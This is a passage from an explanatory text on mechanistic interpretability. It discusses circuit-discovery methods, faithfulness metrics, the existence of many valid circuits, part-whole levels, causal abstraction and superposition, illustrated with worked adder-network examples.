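At the higher threshold, ACDC found almost the same circuit as the earlier researchers. But both circuits have a negative logit difference, so on average they give a wrong variable name a higher logit than the right one. Two methods can therefore produce nearly the same boundary and still exclude much of what the model needs for the task.

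On the indirect-object task, a threshold of 0.0575 gave a circuit with nine heads, all among Wang's 26 but neither of them a negative head. At 0.00398, ACDC kept 443 of 32,923 edges, and the larger circuit contained the negative heads as well as several heads that Wang's team had not listed, such as 9.2 and 11.11. Heads that remain in the circuit at a high threshold are fairly safe members. Heads that appear only at a low threshold may be real members with small effects or may be superfluous, and ACDC alone can't distinguish the two.

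The search order can also matter. In the four-unit example, if ACDC reaches A's edge first, it deletes that edge because removing it changes nothing. B's edge then becomes essential and stays. If ACDC reaches B's edge first, it deletes that one and keeps A's. Conmy and colleagues found that the order affected their results in an experiment on induction.

They also measured how well ACDC recovers circuits that researchers already know. Their measure, the area under the ROC curve, combines results from many thresholds. A value of 1 means perfect separation of members from non-members, and guessing gives about 0.5. On the indirect-object task, ACDC scored 0.869 with replacement activations from contrast prompts and only 0.539 with zeros. Zeros worked better on two tiny transformers that a compiler had built from known programs. ACDC scored 1 on both, compared with 0.679 and 0.200 using activations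 from contrast inputs. The results on the compiled models are more worrying because their true circuits are known, whereas the reference circuit for the indirect-object task may contain mistakes.

### Ranking units with gradients

ACDC has to run the network again for every edge it tests. A simple search on the indirect-object task took eight minutes on an A100, a powerful data-centre chip, but searches that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took hours. Attribution patching is a faster alternative that estimates the effects of all patches at once. If a unit's activation is a on the normal prompt and a′ on the contrast prompt, the estimated effect of patching it is

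(a − a′) · ∂F/∂a

Multiplying the gradient ∂F/∂a by the full change in activation gives the effect the patch would have if the score changed linearly with the activation. The method needs one run on each prompt and one backward pass, which computes the gradients for all the units.

The straight-line assumption can fail badly. Suppose the score equals a unit's activation up to a limit of 1, and the activation is 3 on the normal prompt and 0 on the contrast prompt. Patching the unit would lower the score from 1 to 0. But a small change at 3 doesn't affect the score, so the gradient there is zero and so is the estimated effect. EAP-IG avoids this by using integrated gradients, which average the gradient between the two activations. Here the average is 1/3, and multiplying it by the change of 3 gives the correct effect of 1.

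Conmy and colleagues tested a related method that takes the absolute value of each example's estimate before averaging, so units with a strong negative effect stay near the top of the ranking. A researcher who instead ranks units by their signed effects and keeps the highest will lose the negative heads.

A ranking still doesn't say where the circuit ends. Li and Subramani kept the top 10 per cent of units, but they could have kept 5 or 20. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a set of shared tests from 2025, deals with this by scoring a method across many sizes. Let C_k be the circuit that contains a fraction k of the model's edges, and F(∅) the score with everything ablated. The recovered share of the model's performance is

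f(k) = (F(C_k) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

One of the benchmark's scores is the area under the curve of f(k) as k goes from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The other is the area between the curve and 1, where lower is better. A circuit without negative heads might have an f(k) of 1.2, which would improve the first score but worsen the second. The benchmark can show that one method ranks edges better than another, but a researcher who wants to publish a single circuit still has to choose a size cutoff.

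### Scores that change with the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that go into a faithfulness test. A researcher chooses the size of the units, what to replace the activations with, which token positions to change, and whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths. The test can remove information from a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one, and it can target the circuit or everything outside it. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices. When they varied the method on published circuits, including the one for indirect objects, small changes often produced very different faithfulness scores.

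Some of this variation is reasonable. Wang's averages preserve the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit only has to determine which name. If a researcher used zeros instead, the circuit might also need the units that establish that a name comes next. We should therefore expect the two tests to give different boundaries.

Ablating edges is the right way to test a claim about edges. Wang's team described the indirect-object circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. Suppose a circuit diagram contains heads P and Q with no edge from P to Q. A test that ablates only the heads outside the circuit leaves both intact, so P can still influence Q through the residual stream, and the circuit might pass because of a connection that isn't in the diagram. Ablating the edges outside the circuit would block that connection.

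### Comparing a circuit with random ones

A faithfulness score of 87 per cent is hard to judge without knowing how well other circuits would do. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) proposes statistical tests for this, some of which compare a candidate with randomly drawn circuits. For example, a researcher might want evidence that a candidate is more faithful than at least 90 per cent of random circuits. If it beats 99 out of 100, the evidence is strong, because a circuit that beats only 90 per cent in the long run would do that well about once in 3,000 attempts. Beating 93 would be weak evidence, because a circuit with that 90 per cent rate would do at least as well about one time in five.

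The result also depends on how the researcher draws the random circuits. A circuit of 26 heads will easily beat random sets of five heads, but that is little evidence that its boundary is in the right place. Random circuits of the same size make a fairer comparison. Even then, beating them only shows that the circuit's members are better than an arbitrary selection. Another circuit may do equally well.

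The criteria behind these tests differ somewhat from Wang's. A circuit should preserve the model's performance, include all the information critical to the task, and be as small as possible. In the four-unit example, the smallest perfectly faithful circuits are A with N and B with N. Removing either circuit would leave a unit that can still do the task, so neither contains everything critical. The requirements that a circuit be small and that it be complete therefore conflict whenever a model has redundant parts.

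### Many circuits in one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts how many circuits can fit the same behaviour in networks small enough to search exhaustively. The main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. The researchers trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1 (the same function as the half adder's sum digit). They then ran every possible subgraph with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that gave the right answer on all the test inputs.

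They also looked for ways to interpret each circuit as a series of logic gates. A network can compute XOR in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check for "a but not b" and "b but not a" and accept either. An interpretation counted as valid if the researchers could divide each neuron's activations into zeros and ones in a way that matched the gates. The 85 circuits averaged 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

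As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search covered only the sparser circuits. None of the trained networks had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux's team searched only the last few layers, which have three neurons or fewer each, and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced the behaviour of those layers.

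The number of circuits found depends partly on the criterion. Méloux and colleagues required only faithfulness, meaning that each circuit had to reproduce the network's outputs. In the four-unit example, six circuits are perfectly faithful, because a faithful circuit must include N and at least one of A and B, while U is optional. Only the circuit of A, B and N is also complete and minimal. Applying those two criteria to the XOR network might rule out many of the 85 circuits.

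Applying the three criteria is unlikely to solve the whole problem. Researchers can't test every subset in a large model, and they have to decide how small a gap to accept, so several circuits may pass. The criteria also concern only which units belong, not what they compute, so researchers can't use them to choose between the hundreds of interpretations of a single circuit. Méloux and colleagues considered choosing the sparsest circuit, but found that this didn't leave a single explanation either. They also question whether one extra node is a good enough reason to reject an otherwise different account. They acknowledge that their networks are tiny and far simpler than a language model, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should demonstrate it.

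### Does a useful circuit have to be unique?

One reply, which Méloux and colleagues discuss themselves, is that an explanation only has to be useful. If a circuit predicts what the model will do and allows someone to control it, it may not matter that another circuit does so too. The indirect-object circuit has had some success of this kind. It suggests that the model relies on repetition to rule out the giver, so repeating the recipient's name as well should make the model prefer the giver more often. Wang's team tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives away the milk. The model preferred the giver 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent on ordinary prompts. When the extra sentence repeated the giver's name instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent. The team admits that someone could have thought of these prompts without the circuit,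 but the circuit did lead to a correct prediction despite its large completeness gaps.

The reply works less well for editing and auditing. Suppose two circuits both reproduce a dangerous behaviour, but only one includes a certain head. An editor needs to know whether switching off that head will make a difference. If the circuits predict different results, the editor can find out by experiment. If they predict the same result for every intervention the editor might make, the editor can use either. An auditor has a harder task, because finding one faithful circuit with no sign of deception doesn't rule out another faithful circuit that shows it.

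Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, suggest ways to choose between rival explanations. They cite two research teams who studied the same model and reached accounts that both seemed valid but contradicted each other. Among the qualities they consider most useful for deciding such cases are simplicity, success on data that the researchers did not have when they formed the explanation, and being hard to vary. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

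log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability of the observed data according to the explanation, and k(E) measures its complexity. In other words, a researcher shouldn't add a head to rescue a circuit from a few awkward prompts unless the better fit is worth the added complexity. This is close to what ACDC does when it charges τ for each edge. It also has the same weakness, since different measures of complexity can favour different circuits.

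Another option is to study what the acceptable circuits have in common instead of looking for one correct circuit. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models solve a task in the same way without first describing how either does it. They make variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, assuming this leaves the model's method intact. They then check whether a model's internal representations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. If they can't tell the other model from the variants this way, the score is 1.

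On the indirect-object task, the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. But the method requires a known circuit to decide which components are safe to change, so an error in the circuit's boundary could affect the comparison.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should treat the choice of what to explain, such as neurons, heads or circuits, as a hypothesis that later evidence may overturn. They also warn that every conclusion depends on the method of measurement, and that showing a component matters is different from showing what it does. In one of their examples, suddenly silencing a brain region in zebra finches disrupts the birds' song, but the song recovers after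 permanent damage to the same region. Sudden silencing also disturbs other regions that receive signals from the silenced one, so the immediate disruption does not show what the silenced region itself contributes.

Hu and colleagues point to studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model sizes while the components that carried it out changed. If this is common, researchers may agree on how a model does a task long before they agree on a list of heads. That would help people understand the model, but editing it would still require the list, because an edit has to change particular weights.

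## Arranging the members into compositional levels

A search for a circuit's members produces a flat list, but explanations usually group the members. Wang's team found 26 heads for the indirect-object task, then explained the task mostly in terms of seven classes of head. Any such group may be a part of the circuit in its own right, at a level between its members and the whole, or only a convenient label.

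### Sums and organised wholes

On Craver's account, a group of parts forms a higher-level part of a mechanism if the parts, because of how they are organised, together do something in that mechanism. Following Wimsatt, he contrasts this with an aggregate, whose properties are sums of the properties of its parts. An aggregate property changes in proportion to the parts added or removed, and stays the same when parts trade places. For example, the mass of a hippocampus is the sum of the masses of its cells. Rearranging the cells into another shape wouldn't change the mass, but the result couldn't form a map of a maze.

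Suppose two heads in a model's last layer write directly to the score for the right answer, one adding 3 and the other adding 1. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so neither affects the other. Removing the first lowers the total from 4 to 1, and the total would still be 4 if the heads swapped contributions. The pair is an aggregate, and saying that it raises the score by 4 adds no information beyond what each head does.

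In the induction circuit, the second head uses what the first has written. If the pair raises the logit for "Curie" by 4, removing either head loses the whole 4. The separate losses add up to 8, twice what the pair contributes. A mismatch like this shows that the units' effects don't simply add up, but it doesn't show how the units are organised. Two heads that back each other up produce a mismatch in the other direction, because removing either one alone loses nothing.

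Craver treats the difference as a spectrum and considers pure aggregates rare. The three name movers in GPT-2 small are a mixed case because each raises the recipient's logit directly, as in an aggregate, but the backup heads respond when a researcher removes all three.

The half adder is mixed too. Its sum digit is h1 − 2·h2, so the two neurons' contributions add up. But the neurons can't be swapped, since h2 − 2·h1 gives −2 for the input 0, 1, where the right answer is 1. Removing a neuron also changes what the group computes. With one name mover fewer, a model's output may favour "Mary" less strongly, whereas a half adder without h2 counts ones. The half adder is an organised whole because its two neurons together compute the sum digit, which no single ReLU neuron can do.

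### A full adder made of two half adders

Adding longer binary numbers requires a third input, the carry from the column to the right. In 11 + 11 (3 + 3 in ordinary notation), the left column has to add 1, 1 and a carried 1. A full adder does this for one column. Let c be the incoming carry, and let s1 and c1 be the sum and carry that a first half adder computes from a and b:

s1 = h1 − 2·h2

c1 = h2

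A second half adder then adds c to s1:

k1 = relu(s1 + c)

k2 = relu(s1 + c − 1)

sum = k1 − 2·k2

carry out = c1 + k2

The table covers all eight inputs, because the network responds in the same way to 0, 1 and 1, 0.

| a + b | c | h1, h2 | s1, c1 | k1, k2 | Sum, carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
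| 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

The full adder has two half adders as parts, and each half adder has two neurons as parts. The second half adder runs later because it takes s1 from the first as an input, but it is no higher than the first because it doesn't contain it. The second half adder's neurons, k1 and k2, are below it and below the full adder, but neither above nor below the first half adder.

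This arrangement shows why Craver gives "same level" so little weight. The first half adder is at the same level as the second because neither is a component of the other. It is at the same level as k1 for the same reason, yet k1 is below the second half adder. Numbering the levels the way one numbers layers would therefore require giving the first half adder two different numbers.

We could also group the neurons differently, pairing h1 with k1 because both count ones, and h2 with k2 because both detect a carry. Craver points out that we could likewise divide his dog into a front quarter, a hindquarter and two midsections. Biologists instead look for parts that are fairly self-contained and interact with the rest of the animal at only a few points. The first half adder is such a part, since the rest of the circuit receives only s1 and c1 from it. An engineer could replace it with the version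 in which h2 takes input from h1, and the second half adder would work as before. The pair of h1 and k1 is less self-contained, because k1's input depends on h2.

In the original version each half adder has a layer to itself, so grouping the neurons by layer would give the right answer by luck. In the replacement version, the first half adder spans two layers.

A full adder doesn't need half adders at all. Three neurons in one layer are enough:

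r1 = relu(a + b + c)

r2 = relu(a + b + c − 1)

r3 = relu(a + b + c − 2)

sum = r1 − 2·r2 + 2·r3

carry out = r2 − r3

This network gives the same answers on all eight inputs, but no group of its neurons computes s1. The inputs 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1 produce identical activations, although s1 would be 1 for the first and 0 for the second. So we can't determine whether a network contains a level of half adders just from the fact that it adds correctly.

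### Neurons, features and circuits are not three fixed levels

The talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes features, weights and circuits as three kinds of object, but suggests that the easiest way to think of a feature is as a neuron, such as a car detector. If a feature can be a neuron, then the objects of interpretability research can't always be ranked with neurons at the bottom, features above them and circuits at the top.

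Both cases occur in the full adder. The variable c1, which stands for "a and b are both 1", is the activation of h2. The variable s1, which stands for "exactly one of a and b is 1", exists only as a combination of two neurons' activations, h1 − 2·h2, which k1 and k2 receive through their weights. So h2 carries c1 by itself and also helps carry s1.

The upper half of the ladder, from features to circuits, is sounder because the features in a circuit are parts of it. But this ordering holds only between a circuit and its own members. Similarly, a hippocampal cell can be below its own hippocampus but not below a kidney. Most of a model's neurons are not below its indirect-object circuit, because they are not part of it.

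*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) treats both features and mechanisms as components of a diagram, instead of arranging them in a hierarchy of levels. In this view, the components differ mainly in how much further a researcher can break them down.

### A wheel detector is not part of a car detector

In InceptionV1, a car detector receives input from detectors for windows and wheels. Olah and colleagues write that one can observe "how a car is composed from wheels and windows". Although a wheel is part of a car, the wheel detector is not part of the car detector. It is in an earlier layer, and its activity helps cause the car detector's activity.

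An intervention shows the difference between causing a detector's activity and being part of it. Suppose a researcher runs the network on a photo of an empty room and sets the car detector to an activation it normally has on photos of cars. The car detector is now active while the wheel detectors are not. This is possible if the wheel detectors normally cause the car detector's activity, because an effect can be produced by other means, but not if the car detector's activity consists partly of theirs.

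Some of the confusion comes from the phrase "detecting a car", which can mean the whole process that starts with the pixels or the activation at the end of it. Craver finds the same ambiguity in descriptions of how a connection between brain cells grows stronger. The opening of a receptor is a cause of the stronger connection and a part of the process that produces it. Likewise, the wheel detector is a cause of the car detector's activation and a part of the circuit that recognises cars.

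*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the model, such as a neuron or a direction in activation space, and for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the internal item the vehicle, or carrier, of a representation and what it represents the content. A wheel is part of a car, so the claim that the wheel feature is part of the car feature is true of the contents, but it is false of the carriers.

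The order of processing doesn't have to follow the order of the contents from part to whole. Arora's team asked a language model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Suppose the model gets from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The contents go from a part of Texas to the whole state and back to another part, while each carrier simply affects a later one. Two carriers can also have the same content, such as an early and a later curve detector for the same orientation.

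Carriers and contents need separate evidence. Ablating a unit that responds to any dark circle might affect the recognition of cars just as much as ablating a true wheel detector would. The experiment would show that the unit belongs to the circuit, but not that "wheel detector" is the right name for it. Williams and colleagues note that philosophers disagree about what determines a representation's content, with candidates including the inputs it responds to, the outputs it produces and its relations to other representations. Researchers can often decide which units belong to a circuit without settling that dispute.

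### Does membership pass from whole to part?

An MLP block may be essential to the circuit for addition even if most of its neurons contribute nothing to addition. A neuron can therefore belong to the block without belonging to the circuit. The standard formal theory of parts and wholes assumes that parthood is transitive, meaning that a part of a part is also a part of the whole, but that theory was not designed for working parts.

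Craver discusses a similar case about a pool team. Eric is part of the team and his locks of hair are part of Eric, but his hair is not part of the team. Craver resolves this by following what the parts do. A muscle contraction contributes to Eric's shot, and the shot contributes to the victory, so the contraction contributes to the victory, but Eric's hair contributes to neither the shot nor the victory. Craver argues that the part-whole relation is transitive, at least in many contexts, if a researcher keeps only what is relevant to the behaviour of the whole at every step.

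The full adder illustrates his point. Suppose the incoming carry is always 0. Then k2 is always 0, and the carry out is just c1. The first half adder belongs to the circuit for the carry out because it produces c1. Although h1 is a working part of that half adder, it has no effect on the carry out because it plays no role in producing c1.

If the incoming carry can also be 1, h1 does belong to the circuit for the carry out, although it still doesn't belong to the circuit for c1. On the input 0, 1, 1, the carry out should be 1, but setting h1 to zero makes s1 zero, which makes k2 zero and the carry out wrong.

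Craver's rule is less reliable if membership depends on a threshold. Suppose a researcher keeps only units that account for at least 10 per cent of the score. A block that accounts for 20 per cent passes. A neuron that accounts for 20 per cent of that block's contribution seems important to the block, but fails because it accounts for only 4 per cent of the score.

A block doesn't necessarily belong to a circuit just because neurons inside it do. If one neuron in a block adds 3 to the score and another subtracts 3, removing the whole block leaves the score unchanged, though removing either neuron alone changes it.

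### Causal abstraction

A theory called causal abstraction gives a precise test of whether a description in terms of larger parts fits a network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, start with two models. The low-level model L contains the network's own variables, such as its neurons. The high-level model H is an algorithm that a person can follow. An alignment between them has two components:

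1. A division of the low-level variables into groups that don't overlap. Each high-level variable has one non-empty group, and a further group, which may be empty, holds the variables that the high-level description leaves out.
2. For each high-level variable, a map π that translates the activations in its group into a value of that variable. The map doesn't have to cover every combination of activations.

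These maps also translate whole states of the network (τ) and interventions on it (ω). H is a constructive abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that has a translation,

τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

Here L_i is the network under the intervention, and Solve gives the values that all the variables then take. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then carrying it out in the algorithm.

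For the full adder, let T be the number of ones among a and b, and U the number of ones among s1 and c. The group for T is h1 and h2, whose activations translate to values of T as (0, 0) → 0, (1, 0) → 1 and (2, 1) → 2. The group for U is k1 and k2, with the same map. The algorithm computes T, then U, sets the sum to 1 if U is 1, and adds 1 to the carry out for each of T and U that equals 2.

The usual test is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching done on both models. Suppose the network is running on 0, 0, 1 and a researcher copies in h1 and h2 from a run on 1, 1, 0. Their activations become 2 and 1, so the network returns a sum of 1 and a carry out of 1. In the algorithm, the same intervention changes T from 0 to 2. U is still 1, so the algorithm returns the same sum and carry out.

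A slightly changed version of the algorithm makes the carry out 1 if either T or U is 2, as in an OR gate. It gives the right answer on all eight inputs, because T and U are never both 2. But if a researcher sets both to 2, using activations from two other runs, the network's carry out is 2 while the algorithm's is 1. Geiger's team measure partial agreement with interchange intervention accuracy, the share of such interventions on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If a researcher tries all nine combinations of T and U equally often, the OR version scores 8 out of 9, or about 89 per cent. The failure matters only if we care about a combination that never occurs when the network runs without intervention.

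The example uses T instead of s1 and c1 because the groups must not overlap. The neuron h2 helps represent both digits, so s1 and c1 can't each have their own group. Geiger and colleagues allow a researcher to change coordinates first, for example by describing the two neurons with h1 − 2·h2 and h2 instead of h1 and h2. This loses no information and gives each digit its own variable.

Their worked example is a network with weights set by hand. It takes two pairs of shapes and outputs whether the pairs match, meaning that both contain identical shapes or both contain different ones. The algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair is equal, another for the second pair, and a third that compares them. Each of the first two variables corresponds to four neurons in the first hidden layer, which hold the differences between the numbers that represent the pair's two shapes. For a square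 and a pentagon, two of these neurons have activations of about 0.76 and 0.82 and the others are zero. The shapes are the same only if all four neurons are zero, so a single neuron at zero doesn't show that they are the same.

To get from the network to the algorithm, a researcher drops the second hidden layer, merges each set of four neurons into one variable, and merges the many possible activations into two values, "equal" and "unequal". Geiger's team prove that these three types of operation are enough to build any alignment.

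The example also shows that an alignment doesn't identify the circuit's members. The eight neurons of the second hidden layer go into the left-out group, even though the network uses that layer to compare the two pairs, because the algorithm treats the comparison as a single step and doesn't specify how the network performs it. A neuron in the left-out group may therefore belong to the circuit. A neuron in one of the other groups may also not belong. If a researcher added an idle neuron to a group and wrote a map that ignored its activation, the network and the algorithm would still agree under every intervention. The equation tests only whether the groups behave as the algorithm requires, so a researcher still has to test whether each neuron in a group contributes.

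Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, object that interchange intervention accuracy compares only the final outputs, so it doesn't directly check the intermediate steps. They propose four checks. Two compare internal states, testing whether each step of the explanation matches the corresponding step of the network and whether the explanation still matches after several steps in a row. The other two test whether the network's output stays the same when the researcher replaces one step, or a series of steps from the beginning, with the explanation's version.

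Palumbo and colleagues treat single steps and series of steps separately because small errors in each step can add up to a large error in the whole. If the descriptions of the two half adders are each wrong on 5 per cent of inputs, the combined description could be wrong on 10 per cent. With 20 such steps, it could be wrong on every input, so checking each step no longer guarantees anything about the whole. They note that an influential study of modular addition, by Nanda and others, checked the steps individually but didn't check series of them.

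### The compositional interpretability framework

Causal abstraction tests an algorithm that someone has already proposed, but Gauderis and colleagues want a method that finds the parts. They also cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that makes causal abstraction look less demanding. Any algorithm can fit any network if the maps from neurons to high-level variables can be arbitrarily complicated, probably because a sufficiently complicated map can perform the algorithm's computation itself.

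The framework separates a model's syntax from its semantics. The syntax is a diagram of components and the connections between them, and the semantics is what each component computes. A researcher can explain a component from its place in the diagram or from its input-output behaviour, and the two explanations have to agree. For example, if a researcher labels the first two neurons of an adder "half adder" because of their place in the diagram, those neurons must also turn the inputs a and b into the correct two digits.

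Gauderis and colleagues regard a network's depth as an implementation choice, because a computation that takes several layers can often be flattened, and one that takes a single layer can often be spread over several, as in the two versions of the full adder. They conclude that the basic units of computation are defined by their function and need not coincide with layers.

Many diagrams can describe the same model, so the framework prefers the one that takes the least information to write down. The cost of a description M is

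L(M) = L(D) + Σ L(f)

where L(D) is the cost of the diagram and L(f) is the cost of describing a component f. The sum counts each kind of component once, however often it appears. A further cost covers how hard the components are for a person to understand.

A table of answers for a circuit that adds two four-digit binary numbers has 256 rows of five digits each, or 1,280 digits. We can instead describe a single full adder, whose table has only 16 output digits, and explain how to connect four of them. The second description is much shorter, even with the connections included. Gauderis and colleagues call this kind of change compressive refinement. It improves the explanation only if the information it saves outweighs any added difficulty in understanding the new components.

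This gives a clear reason to introduce an intermediate level when the same part recurs or the parts are much simpler than the whole, but it doesn't guarantee that those parts exist in the network. Suppose a researcher starts by treating the three-neuron full adder as a single component. The framework would accept two half adders as a refinement because they compute the same function, even though the network contains no half adders. Trying to copy in s1 from another run would expose the mistake, because the network has no s1 to copy. Gauderis and colleagues leave combining their method with causal tests to future work.

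The paper's claim that shorter descriptions are easier for people to understand is also conditional. The proof assumes a measure of length that already ranks descriptions by how easily people understand them, and nobody has a general measure of that kind. The paper is theoretical and doesn't apply the full method to a trained model.

Williams and colleagues question whether researchers should look for a single correct division. In biology, one mechanism often contains another, and which one matters depends on whether a scientist wants to explain an animal's behaviour or a chemical reaction in its cells. They suggest judging a division by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention. This is sensible when choosing between descriptions that all fit, such as the full adder as two half adders or as four neurons. But a useful division has to hold up when researchers intervene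 on the network, and the three-neuron network shows that some divisions fail this test.

### When the mechanism lies partly outside the system

So far, the levels have run from a whole down to the parts inside it. In *Beyond Componential Constitution in the Brain*, Anderson argues that some functions in the nervous system don't fit this pattern. He distinguishes the system that shows a behaviour from the mechanism responsible for it. A car accelerates because of its engine, accelerator and fuel tank, so the mechanism includes only some parts of the car. A neuron fires because charged particles cross its membrane, and some of those particles start outside the neuron. If a person multiplies with pencil and paper, the mechanism includes the pencil and paper, which are outside the person.

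His main example is the starburst amacrine cell in the mammalian retina. Its branches extend outwards from the cell body, and each branch releases its chemical signal in response to motion in one outward direction. The mechanism behind this response includes inputs from other cells and inhibition from the branches of neighbouring cells, as well as the branch's own channels, so it is larger than the branch and not a part of it.

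Anderson rejects the reply that the real system is the whole network of cells, because the same network makes one branch prefer rightward motion and another prefer leftward motion, and so has neither preference as a whole. He proposes a broader relation, the enabling constraint, which holds when something changes the relative probabilities of the possible outcomes of a system's activity. The constraint can come from the system's own level or from a higher or lower one.

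We say that an induction head continues repeated sequences, but the mechanism also includes a separate previous-token head. Similarly, the car detector responds to cars because of window and wheel detectors in an earlier layer. A researcher who looked for the explanation only inside the induction head or the car detector would miss these other members.

The objection is less of a problem for the criteria for membership. Anderson accepts that a mechanism consists of its parts, and disputes only that they must all lie within, or below, the system whose behaviour they explain. A researcher can allow for this by defining the behaviour first and looking for members anywhere in the network. A rule that counted every enabling constraint as a member would be too permissive, because many things earlier in a network, including the super weight in Llama-7B, change the probabilities of its outputs.

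Neighbouring cells in the retina inhibit each other, forming loops. A transformer has no loops within a single forward pass, so any outside influence on a unit is an ordinary cause from earlier in the pass, which researchers can test by patching.

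## Judging membership when features share neurons

The half adder's neuron h2 helps represent two digits, but a change of coordinates separates them because there are as many neurons as digits. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so no change of coordinates can give every feature its own variable. Superposition is a common explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things.

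### Why sparse features can share neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks on made-up features, so they knew exactly what the networks had to represent. Each network compresses n features into a hidden layer of m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = relu(Wᵀh + b)

Column W_i of the matrix is the direction that represents feature i in the hidden layer. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, giving more weight to more important features.

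A network with five features and a hidden layer of two numbers stored more of the features when they were sparser, meaning more often zero. If all the features were active all the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and ignored the rest. When each feature was zero 80 per cent of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

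The formula for the error explains why. Suppose that only feature i is active, with a value of 1, and let I_i be its importance. The error is then

I_i (1 − relu(‖W_i‖² + b_i))² + Σ_{j≠i} I_j relu(W_j · W_i + b_j)²

The first term is zero if the network recovers feature i at full strength. The second term is interference, the amount by which feature i makes other features look active. If two features' directions are more than 90 degrees apart, their dot product is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero, so interference between them adds nothing to the loss as long as only one is active. Without the ReLU, any overlap adds to the loss, which is why linear networks never stored more features than they had dimensions.

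Sparsity matters because it makes collisions rare. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, adds a second condition, that the network can tolerate small errors, and suggests that frequent or safety-critical features may need cleaner directions. Interference can also make a network easier to attack. In the toy models, vulnerability to adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake) more than tripled as superposition formed.

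Elhage's team thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. The toy models do reproduce some familiar observations, such as layers that contain both polysemantic neurons and neurons with one clear meaning.

### Three features in two neurons

For three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, according to Elhage and colleagues. Let the two hidden numbers be the activations of two neurons and let the features have these directions:

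d1 = (1, 0)

d2 = (−1/2, √3/2)

d3 = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The network reads feature i as relu(d_i · h). Any two of the directions have a dot product of −1/2. If only feature 2 is active, h equals d_2, so the network reads feature 2 as 1 and the others as relu(−1/2), which is 0. The network recovers any feature exactly when that feature is the only one active.

If features 1 and 2 are both active, h is (1/2, √3/2). The reading for feature 1 is 1/2, and the reading for feature 2 is −1/4 + 3/4, which is also 1/2, so each feature has halved the other's reading. If all three features are active, their directions cancel and every reading is 0.

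To see when this is a good bargain, suppose that each feature independently has a value of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Two active features cause a squared error of 1/2, and three cause an error of 3, so the average error is

3p²(1 − p) · 1/2 + p³ · 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

The network could instead give features 1 and 2 a neuron each and always output the average, p, for feature 3. The average error would then be p(1 − p), which is larger than the triangle's error whenever p is below 1/3. The triangle's error is about 12 times smaller at p = 0.05 but more than twice as large at p = 0.5.

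The next table shows what happens to the readings for features 1, 2 and 3, in that order, when a researcher intervenes.

| Active | Intact | Neuron 1 set to zero | Neuron 2 set to zero | Feature 1's own contribution subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Feature 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 3/4, 0 | 0, 1/4, 1/4 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Feature 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 3/4 | 0, 1/4, 1/4 | 0, 0, 1 |
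| Features 1 and 2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0, 3/4, 0 | 1/2, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |

Setting neuron 1 to zero erases feature 1 and lowers feature 2 from 1 to 3/4. So if a behaviour depends only on feature 2, neuron 1 accounts for a quarter of the reading and neuron 2 for the rest. Membership is then a matter of degree, and whether neuron 1 is included depends on the threshold. It would be included if neurons had to account for at least 20 per cent of the reading, but not if they had to account for at least 30 per cent. Neuron 1 also contributes to all three features, so it can belong to more than one of their circuits.

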